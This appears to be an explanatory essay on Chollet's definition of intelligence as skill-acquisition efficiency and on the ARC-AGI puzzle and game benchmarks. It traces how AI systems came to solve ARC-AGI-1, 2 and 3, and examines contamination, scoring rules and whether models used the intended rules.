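*On the Measure of Intelligence* mainly argues that developers can raise a system's skill without making it any better at handling the unfamiliar. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM did, or supply more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has met along with the right action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar one in its memory and repeats the action stored with it. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game through lookup alone.

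His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions within days found reliable ways to beat it. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Two systems with the same score may perform very differently on the next task. Chollet proposes defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. He says this is a useful definition, not the only correct one.

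He also distinguishes degrees of generalisation, meaning the ability to handle unfamiliar situations. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position doesn't generalise at all, because no position is new to it. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs the system hasn't seen. Broad generalisation means handling a whole field of activity, including situations the system's creators couldn't have foreseen. A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new kinds of task that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

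In 2019 he thought that only living things were capable of extreme generalisation and that even the most advanced AI arguably lacked broad generalisation. His view of AI looks out of date, since OpenAI's agents make repairs to its private infrastructure, which is hard to describe as local generalisation.

A situation can be new to a system without being new to the people who made it. Suppose an engineer studies a puzzle family, works out a rule that solves it, and writes the rule into a program. The program has never seen the test puzzles, but the engineer has already done the hard part of solving them. Chollet therefore asks for developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. The argument from puzzle solving to generality depends on this stricter kind of novelty, so the held-out puzzles have to be secret from the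 developers too.

### The four quantities

The definition depends on scope, priors, experience and generalisation difficulty.

Scope is the range of tasks under consideration and how much each one matters. Chollet rejects the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted and chooses the range of human tasks. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can swim, climb and play basketball, even though human bodies didn't evolve for any of these activities. The same person would be helpless on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a computer that follows a very simple rule and always goes to the farthest unvisited point.

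Priors are whatever a system starts with that is relevant to the task. To compare systems fairly with people, François Chollet wants tests that assume only what people are born with. He takes his list of these priors from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that covers basic expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and geometry. On this view, a test shouldn't use words or even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean.

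Experience is the relevant new information that a system receives in training, so repeating a lesson it has already learned adds none. If a fast learner needs only the first ten of a hundred training steps to learn a lesson, the other ninety don't count as experience, but all hundred count for a learner that needed them.

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from the training. Chollet illustrates it with labelled points on a line. The training examples are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. One of the simplest rules that fits them is "true if the number is above zero". The test is −0.1, and the correct label is true, so the rule fails. A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would succeed, but that program is longer. The simplest rule that fits past examples can therefore leave out information that a learner will need later.

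He measures all this in bits, by the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of that program still missing once you have the system's initial state and the simplest program that fits the training examples. (The prose of the paper calls it the fraction that these "explain", but the formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained, which is what the argument needs.) Priors and experience are fractions of the same length. Each task then contributes

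value × expected (skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience))

to the system's intelligence, and the total is an average over all the tasks in the scope. "Expected" means averaged over the different courses that training might take, with nothing added for those in which the system fails to reach the required skill.

In an invented example, a task's shortest adequate solution is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 200 relevant bits, so their priors are 0.2. The fast learner picks up the remaining 800 bits in training without waste. The slow one keeps missing things and needs 3,800 bits of relevant information, much of it repeated, so its experience adds up to more than the whole solution. Generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both, and both always reach the required skill, which counts as 1. A third system has the entire solution built in.

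| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.4 |
| Slow learner | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 / 4.0 = 0.1 |
| Solution built in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 / 1 = 0 |

Three systems do the task equally well, but the one that learned fast counts as four times as intelligent as the one that learned slowly. The third doesn't count as intelligent at all, because nothing in the test was new to it.

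### Does efficiency matter?

A hospital that buys software to find fractures on X-rays has no reason to care how many X-rays the software trained on. Chollet accepts that skill at a task is the right thing to measure if you only want the software to do that task.

Learning efficiency matters when the task changes. If a hospital installs a new kind of scanner and has only fifty images from it, software that needs a million is no use. The same is true wherever examples are rare, expensive or dangerous to collect. Tasks that nobody prepared a system for seldom come with much training data. So efficiency matters even to someone who cares only about what a system can do, because it affects which new tasks the system can learn.

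But this is a reason to care whether a system learns efficiently *enough*. Suppose a machine needs ten times as much practice as a person but can get it overnight in a simulation. By Chollet's measure it is much less intelligent than the person, but it may be the better learner for an employer. Chollet mentions efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk as alternatives, which he says could be added to the definition. In 2019 he thought efficiency with information was the most useful for guiding research. He may have been right, but a buyer would often choose a different kind of efficiency.

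The measure can also fail to reward breadth. A task that a system can't learn adds nothing to its score, so the formula rewards breadth as long as somebody chooses a wide range of tasks beforehand. For fair comparisons, however, Chollet recommends tasks that both systems can learn, so a system that could also learn many other tasks would get no credit for them. This is a sensible way to compare speed of learning, but it leaves out much of what people mean by "general".

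### Can anyone measure it?

Nobody can calculate the score exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. Chollet suggests using a computable approximation as a target for research. He also concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical, so he advises comparing only systems with similar priors.

According to the paper, AI systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not take that test. A language model trained on a large share of the internet has far more than a newborn's expectations about objects and numbers, so a strict reading of this rule would exclude almost every system that people now want to compare. Only relevant knowledge counts, and tax law is no help with coloured grids, but the internet also contains a great many puzzles, and nobody knows how much of a model's training data is relevant.

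A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a prior. Chollet separates knowledge about the world, which a fair test should control for, from built-in strategies for learning, which he regards as part of intelligence. He concedes in a footnote that the distinction is subjective, since knowledge also helps people learn. A model that has practised on a million invented reasoning problems may have gained better ways of learning, which would make it more intelligent, or knowledge of how such problems tend to go, which would raise its skill without making it more intelligent. It could easily have gained both, and the formula has no way to separate the two.

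The same paper introduced ARC, which is scored by the fraction of tasks solved rather than by the formula. The score therefore measures skill, but under conditions meant to stop anyone from gaining that skill through extensive built-in knowledge or training data. Each task gives 3.3 examples on average, and the solver gets three attempts and must also work out the size of the output grid. The original set had 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, 200 of which were private. Every task was different, and the knowledge the tasks assumed was supposed to be close to Core Knowledge. Chollet also chose tasks that he thought would be hard to generate artificially in large numbers.

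These conditions closely match the premises of the argument from puzzles, and they are much easier to check than the formula. Outsiders can ask whether the private tasks stayed private, whether somebody found a way to make similar ones, and whether a high score predicts anything else. The paper says a good benchmark should establish the last of these by comparing success on the test with success on a range of real tasks, but it doesn't include that comparison among its goals for ARC.

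## What did the first two sets of ARC puzzles show once AI solved them?

François Chollet released the first ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019, and AI took about five years to solve most of them. The second set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in early 2025 and took less than a year and a half.

Both sets of puzzles use the same format. Each puzzle has a few examples, typically three, and each example is a pair of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to make the same change to a new "before" grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and contestants now get two attempts at each test grid, down from three.

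### One puzzle worked through

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a puzzle whose rule is easy to state. The version here keeps the rule but uses invented objects.

| Grid | Objects from top to bottom, with their size in cells | Objects left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue 2, yellow 4, red 3 | yellow |
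| Example 2 | green 3, grey 6, orange 5, blue 3 | grey, orange |
| Test | red 6, yellow 2, blue 4, green 3 | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be to keep the yellow object, to keep the largest one, or to remove the top and bottom ones. The second example has no yellow object and leaves two objects, so only the last of these rules fits both. Removing the top and bottom objects from the test grid leaves yellow and blue, which is the right answer.

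The rule "remove the two smallest objects" also fits both examples, but on the test grid it would leave red and blue, which is wrong. No set of examples can exclude every rival rule, so the solver has to find the same rule natural as the puzzle's maker did. Most people think of "top and bottom" here without noticing a choice.

### Secret puzzles and human testers

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training puzzles, 120 public evaluation puzzles, and two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize tests commercial models on one hidden set, called semi-private because its puzzles are sent to the companies' servers and could leak. It uses the other, the private set, to decide its contests, and those puzzles never leave its control.

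ARC Prize also had two people attempt the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and they scored 97% and 98%. Beger and colleagues cite an average of 64% from a larger study of the public evaluation puzzles, which are somewhat easier. A system that scores 80% on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore well above or well below human level, depending on which people it is compared with.

Between two and ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and the final set includes only puzzles that at least two of them solved. As Chollet and colleagues say, this shows that people with no training can solve all of the puzzles. A single person might still be unable to solve them all, since a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would qualify.

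### From 21% to 98.5%

The first contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts programming competitions. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) reports that the best program solved about 21% of the hidden puzzles with three guesses at each, and the runner-up about 19%. The main results since then look like this:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
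|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best program in the first contest | about 21% | |
| 2024 | The ARChitects, best score in the 2024 contest | 53.5% | |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview version | 75.7% or 87.5% | |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | | 24.03% |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, winner of the 2026 contest | | 91.25% |

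These scores come from different hidden sets, so small differences between them mean little. The big jumps are real.

The o3 result was the most surprising at the time. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that OpenAI's language models had gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. The two o3 scores came from different amounts of computing. The model got the lower score by making six attempts at each puzzle and combining them into its answers, which cost about $26 a puzzle. It got the higher score with 1,024 attempts at each, which cost about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

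Contest entries work under much tighter limits. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), they get four modest graphics chips, no internet connection, and at most twelve hours for all 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes each. The best entry in 2025 solved fewer than a quarter of the private puzzles under these conditions. Commercial models were already ahead. ARC Prize (2025) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 37.6% that December. Later that month, the start-up Poetiq reached 75% by putting its own harness around GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That score covered only the public puzzles, which may have been in any model's training data.

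ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private set for 2026, the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest. The results came out on 4 December. Faisal (2026) says in *ARC Prize 2026*, a short news report, that four teams passed the target and that Chen came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. Chen's score is in one respect better evidence than the commercial scores, because the winning system could not send the puzzles anywhere and ARC Prize had never shown them to a company.

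Both sets are now saturated. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They may all fail on the same one or two puzzles, and if so, those puzzles should probably be checked for errors.

### Searching for a program

The leading entries in 2020 mostly used program search, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). A programmer writes a list of basic operations on grids, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring. The computer tries combinations of them until one turns every "before" grid in the examples into its "after" grid, then runs that combination on the test grid. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since 100 operations can form 10 billion five-step sequences.

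Even so, Chollet wrote in 2024 that brute-force search could have solved up to half of ARC-AGI-1 years earlier. This is a problem for the benchmark, because a program could solve those puzzles by mechanically trying everything on a list, which isn't what people mean by intelligence.

ARC-AGI-2 is less susceptible to this. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a search program with no neural network. It looks for the program that describes the examples most compactly, and it solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with NVARC's 2025 system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which suggests the two methods solve somewhat different puzzles.

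Language models can narrow the search by proposing programs worth trying. Nguyen and Trinh describe an early version by Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. The title of Greenblatt's write-up, as listed in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), gives the score as 50%. GPT-4o scored about 5% when it answered directly. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

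The next step was a loop in which a model proposes several programs, software runs them on the examples, and the model uses the errors to propose better ones. Jeremy Berman's version used instructions in English instead of Python and scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Eric Pang's used Python, built up a library of useful pieces as it went, and scored 77.1% and 26.0%. Chollet guessed that o3 did something similar internally, searching among possible chains of thought as if each were a program in English, though OpenAI had not said how o3 worked.

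A program can pass this check and still be wrong. "Remove the two smallest objects" reproduces both examples in the puzzle above, so a loop that stops at the first program that passes might stop at this one.

### Training on the test puzzle

The 2024 and 2025 contest winners relied on test-time training, in which a model keeps learning during the test. Three examples are very little to learn from, so the software makes more. It hides one example and has the model predict it from the other two, then repeats this with rotated grids and swapped colours. Each round changes the model's parameters a little, and by the end they suit this one puzzle. The ARChitects' system then generated several candidate answers, and rotated and reflected the puzzle to check how much probability the model assigned to each answer in each version.

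This is closer to what Chollet wanted than the memorising he objected to, because the system acquires a skill during the test. But it has a lot of practice before the test, as NVARC trained its model on 3.26 million samples, many of them variations on computer-generated puzzles.

Much of the jump from 24% to over 85% in a single year probably came from better general models. When ARC Prize tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that Alibaba released in August 2026, it scored 42.4%, well above the previous year's winner, although the test had no time limit. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a different Qwen model write and test programs separately, and a further step inspects their work and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder credits many complementary choices, including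 ways of fitting a large model into little memory, rather than any single idea.

Nguyen and Trinh got a similar result with lower scores, raising another Qwen model from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of the gain came from how they ran the model: when they cut off its thinking, in what order it tackled the puzzles, and whether it checked its answer with a program. None of this made the model better at abstraction. We would expect this kind of progress if accuracy on these puzzles had become mainly an engineering problem, as ARC Prize argued in 2025.

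### Seven million parameters

Some of the most interesting systems are very small. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, while GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many. The model starts with a rough answer and a set of internal working notes. It updates the notes by comparing them with the puzzle and the answer, then revises the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-3 scored zero, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

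In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network learned from the training puzzles and from the examples in the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. For about twenty minutes, it searches for the shortest description of all the puzzle's grids, including the missing one, since a rule such as "the top and bottom objects disappear" shortens the description. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

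People who knew the puzzle format designed these small networks to work on coloured grids. None of the networks can read a sentence, add up a bill or play noughts and crosses. So a respectable score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't show that a system is general, whatever the puzzles are thought to require.

CompressARC is the hardest case for the theory behind the test. It had no practice puzzles, so neither leaks nor training data can explain its score. It learns a new skill from three examples, which is what skill-acquisition efficiency is supposed to reward, yet it has no breadth. Chollet could answer that its designers built in the relevant priors, and that his formula averages over a wide range of tasks, most of which CompressARC can't attempt. Both points are fair, but the second implies that the formula needs a wide range of tasks to measure general intelligence, and ARC contains only one kind.

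A defender of the benchmark can also point out that small networks still score low on the harder puzzles. The ones above fall to 8% or less on ARC-AGI-2. More recent ones do better, but are still far below 85%. *ARCANA* (2026) reports 32.5% with 48 million parameters, and Faisal mentions a network with 76 million that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. Perhaps the harder puzzles do need something broader, or perhaps specialized networks will solve them after another year of development. Anyone who treats a high ARC-AGI-2 score as a sign of generality is assuming the first explanation, which seems less well supported now that small networks score higher.

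### Signs of preparation

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, although the puzzles were supposed to be impossible to prepare for. The rules allowed this because the public training puzzles exist to teach the format. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody could say how much it helped. OpenAI released a different version of o3 to the public in April 2025.

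The best-known clue comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize sends puzzles to models as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. Yet the model wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's own software assigns those colours to 3 and 6. The input didn't include this mapping, so the model must have learned it in training. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model.

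Knowing the colour code doesn't help solve a puzzle. It shows that the model had seen the format, but not that it had seen the test puzzles. Chollet and colleagues worry that, even without a leak, a model that has studied the public puzzles intensively can do well on the private ones if the two are similar enough. They believe this is happening with both ARC sets, but can't tell whether it is deliberate or how many points it adds.

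An experiment by Beger and colleagues suggests that familiarity with the usual format helps. They gave GPT-5.2 puzzles from both sets, changing only the symbols used in place of the usual digits. Accuracy was substantially lower on both sets in each of two runs. Swapping the colours would hardly affect a person solving the puzzles as coloured squares. The experiment may overstate the problem a little, because unfamiliar notation can slow down even a solver who has never practised the puzzles, just as Roman numerals make long division harder. Even so, a model that had simply grasped the rules should have lost much less accuracy.

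Practice on generated puzzles also has limits. Nguyen and Trinh wrote 12,000 rules, generated 95,993 new puzzles from them, and trained NVARC's small model on those puzzles. Its average score didn't improve, but further training on 1,920 real puzzles raised it from 28.96% to 31.72%. This counts against the idea that anyone can get a high score by training a model on enough imitation puzzles, though it doesn't show that practice is useless, because the model had already practised heavily.

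Benefiting from this kind of preparation also takes some ability. The private puzzles have different rules from the public ones, so a system that couldn't generalise at all would gain nothing from studying the public set. Chollet and colleagues accept this, and say that reasoning models have shown "non-zero fluid intelligence". A model that prepares for ARC and then passes has generalised to puzzles slightly different from those it studied, though its score doesn't measure how different they were.

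### Right answer, wrong rule

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has tried to find out what models are doing when they get a puzzle right. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) explains one of the group's complaints about the original ARC, which was that solving a single puzzle about, say, inside and outside doesn't show a robust grasp of the idea. The group's alternative, ConceptARC, tests each of 16 simple concepts with 30 puzzles, all meant to be easy for people.

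Beger and colleagues, who include Mitchell, gave these 480 puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models had to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit them. When four of the researchers classified the same rules independently, any two agreed about 85% of the time.

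The puzzle about top and bottom objects comes from this study. Claude gave the intended rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two, which fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead picked the second smallest of the colour numbers that appeared least often. This happened to give the right answer, so it would have received full credit on an ordinary benchmark.

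When o3 received the puzzles as text and could run Python, it got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, while people did so for about 7% of theirs. The 7% figure is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify roughly 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because people saw pictures while the models saw numbers. Treating 3 as bigger than 2 is a more understandable mistake when the input is only numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take the same shortcuts if given the same input, and that nobody has tested this. A model's stated rule may also differ from the one it used, though the rule and the grid matched in over 90% of the cases they examined. Still, nearly three quarters of o3's correct answers rested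 on the intended rule, which is a lot of real abstraction for a system that some people dismissed as a memoriser.

When the puzzles were given as pictures, o3's score instead made it look worse at abstraction than it was. It got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so it often understood what to do but failed to draw it. Low ARC scores can therefore mislead too, which matters because ARC Prize's case against earlier models rested on their low scores.

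These models are old, and Beger and colleagues haven't repeated the analysis on models that score above 90%. Stronger models may well use the intended rule more often, but checking would take people some weeks of reading. Until somebody does that, we can't tell from the 2026 scores how often models use the intended rule.

### What Chollet said before and after

In 2019 Chollet argued that ARC could "measure a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence", and that it allowed fair comparisons of general intelligence between people and AI. Psychologists use "fluid intelligence" to mean the ability to work things out on the spot, rather than knowing them already.

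When o3 came close to solving the first set in December 2024, Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and described o3 as able to adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He also wrote that ARC was "not an acid test for AGI", that passing it didn't amount to achieving AGI, and that o3 still failed at some very easy tasks. He predicted that o3 might score below 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score over 95%.

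By January 2026 the praise was more reserved. Chollet and colleagues wrote that the performance of reasoning models remained tied to what the models had learned about a field. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now describes what the first two sets measured as "passive fluid intelligence". This description drops the word "general" and adds "passive" to distinguish those sets from ARC-AGI-3, in which the system has to explore.

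It is partly fair to call this moving the goalposts, because the 2019 claim was stronger than anything Chollet has claimed for the puzzles since AI solved them. But he denied that a pass would mean AGI before any machine had passed. By his own account, he said so dozens of times in 2024. He also had a good reason to retreat, since the original claim depended on nobody being able to prepare for the puzzles, and that stopped being true.

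ARC Prize was also too pessimistic about how much computing power the puzzles would require. In 2025 it said that closing the accuracy gap was mainly a matter of engineering, but that closing the efficiency gap would need new science. A year later four teams had passed 85% on the contest's small computer. These entries used little computing power to solve the puzzles, but the open models behind an entry like Frieder's had already been trained on an enormous amount of text. The kind of efficiency Chollet cares about, learning from little experience, may therefore be as far off as he thought, but the contest could not measure it.

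Since 2024 Chollet has offered a different standard. He says AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Solving a fixed set of puzzles can't show that AI has met this standard, because somebody might later write a harder set. ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, a few months before AI solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-2.

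## What did AI show by beating games whose rules it was not told?

On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The General Problem Solver of 1957 needed a programmer to supply all of that before it could begin, and the first two ARC sets gave the solver examples of correct answers. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the human score at 100% and the score of leading AI at 0.26%.

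### How the games work

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. A game uses some or all of five keys, an undo button and clicks on single cells. ARC Prize tells the player which of these are available but not what they do. It also tells both people and AI models that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. In other unfamiliar situations, they might not know there is anything to win.

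ARC Prize set up a game studio to make the games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers could assume only the core knowledge that Chollet wanted the earlier puzzles to rely on, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide. They used no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and no conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

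The designers also had a practical test of whether two games were different enough. If each game took a 200-line program to solve, but a single program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both, the games were probably too similar. Two mazes that differed only in colour would fail. The test only compares the ARC games with each other, so it can't establish that a game is unlike everything in a model's training data. The designers tried to avoid similarities with existing video games, but training data drawn from much of the internet includes descriptions of many games.

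The levels were also checked to make sure that luck wasn't enough to win. A program that presses buttons at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The limit was looser for the introductory levels, and random play wins one of those about once in 355 attempts.

Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps another 55 for its contest. It gave the hidden games a wider range of mechanics and little overlap with the public set, to make them harder to prepare for than the earlier puzzles.

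### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many moves the AI makes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human number of moves by the AI's number and squares the result. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on, so later levels count for more.

Here is an invented game with five levels and a human baseline of 10 moves on each.

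| Level | Weight | AI's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | not finished | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | 2.5 |

The AI scores 2.5/15, or about 17%, even though it finished four of the five levels. Without the squaring, it would score 30%. The final score is the average over all the games.

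ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, so thinking doesn't lower a model's score. But it stops a model after five times the median human number of moves on a level. A model that finishes on its last permitted move gets 1/25, or 4%, for that level.

A player can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by using fewer moves than the baseline. ARC Prize's current rules limit the level score to 1.15. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* instead limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of 1.32, although the accompanying text gives the limit as 115%. Under both versions, the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A player that fails only the last of five levels can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

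Because of the extra credit, an AI can score 100% without matching people on every level. If it takes 8 moves on each of the first four levels and 11 on the fifth, its weighted total is 15.6, which ARC Prize caps at 15. Under the paper's formula, it could take 16 moves on the fifth level and still score 100%. ARC Prize's description of a 100% score as matching or beating the human baseline on every level is therefore slightly too strong. A perfect score does require finishing every level of every game.

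### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize recruited nearly 500 members of the public to play in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each of the 414 candidate games, and each person got one attempt. A game could go into the benchmark only if at least two people finished it. "Humans score 100%" means that every game in the benchmark passed this test, not that the average person scored 100%.

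In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI applied the scoring rule to ARC Prize's records of play and estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

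momom2, a pseudonymous critic who read the whole technical paper, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to get a dramatic result. The complaint is fair about the slogan. ARC Prize discarded games that people couldn't finish, set the standard by the people who succeeded, and then compared the result with a model that had to play every game. A group of ten people has a much better chance of producing two winners than one person has of winning.

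The scoring is a less convincing explanation for how badly AI did. A player that finished only the first of five levels, as efficiently as people do, would score 1/15, or 6.7%. In March the best models averaged half a percent or less, so they were mostly failing the introductory levels or taking far too many moves to finish them. No reasonable change to the scoring would have made that a good result.

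momom2 also objected that the scoring was close to a yes-or-no measure. Scores in between did appear later, but an average of 30% can come from a model that plays some games very well and gets nowhere in the rest. ARC Prize eventually noticed something like this pattern itself.

The baseline has changed once. At first it was the second-best human player on each level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April it became the median of the people who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if an even number completed it. One reason for the change was that, in at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest number of moves out of reach, so a baseline set by one very good player penalised everyone who guessed wrong.

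ARC Prize raised the limit on level scores from 1 to 1.15 on the same day. Under the old limit, someone could beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still finish below 100%. ARC Prize said the two changes together added about half a percentage point to human and AI scores. The changes could matter more for a model that plays about as efficiently as people, but they can't explain much of what happened next.

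### From under 1% to 100%

The table gives the main results on the semi-private games. The two harnesses differ in what they let a model remember between moves.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
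| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, which gave little sign of the progress to come. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) then reported the first large jump, including wins in five public games that no model had beaten before. Less than six months after the launch, Astra had a nearly perfect score.

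Only some models can beat games whose rules they weren't told. ARC Prize's results table lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% in October and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.55% in November. The table doesn't show which harness produced each score, so these figures may understate what the two models could do with better memory.

### How Astra played

ARC Prize found that Astra represented each game with a compact set of symbols. In one game the player has to change the length of coloured mechanisms, which Astra referred to by their colour numbers. It wrote one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Other notes recorded where the controls were, which way the player was facing and what each action did. Nobody had given Astra this notation, and it adapted the notes to each game.

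Claude Opus 5 had already done something similar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. ARC Prize thought Astra's notes were more precise and contained more information in less space.

In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for guards on patrol. It wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened. This is good evidence that Astra was modelling how the game worked, because a player that had found a lucky sequence of moves would have no predictions to check. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize keeps this trial separate from its comparison with people.

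With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline represents the typical person who completed the level, so it is harder to beat than one that includes people who failed.

Once the strongest models understood a game, they generally played it about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize's designers had expected the number of moves to keep separating people from AI, since even a model that solved a game would probably need much more exploration. Brute-force methods did need more. In a 2025 preview contest, both leading entries tried as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination, and the better one scored 12.58%.

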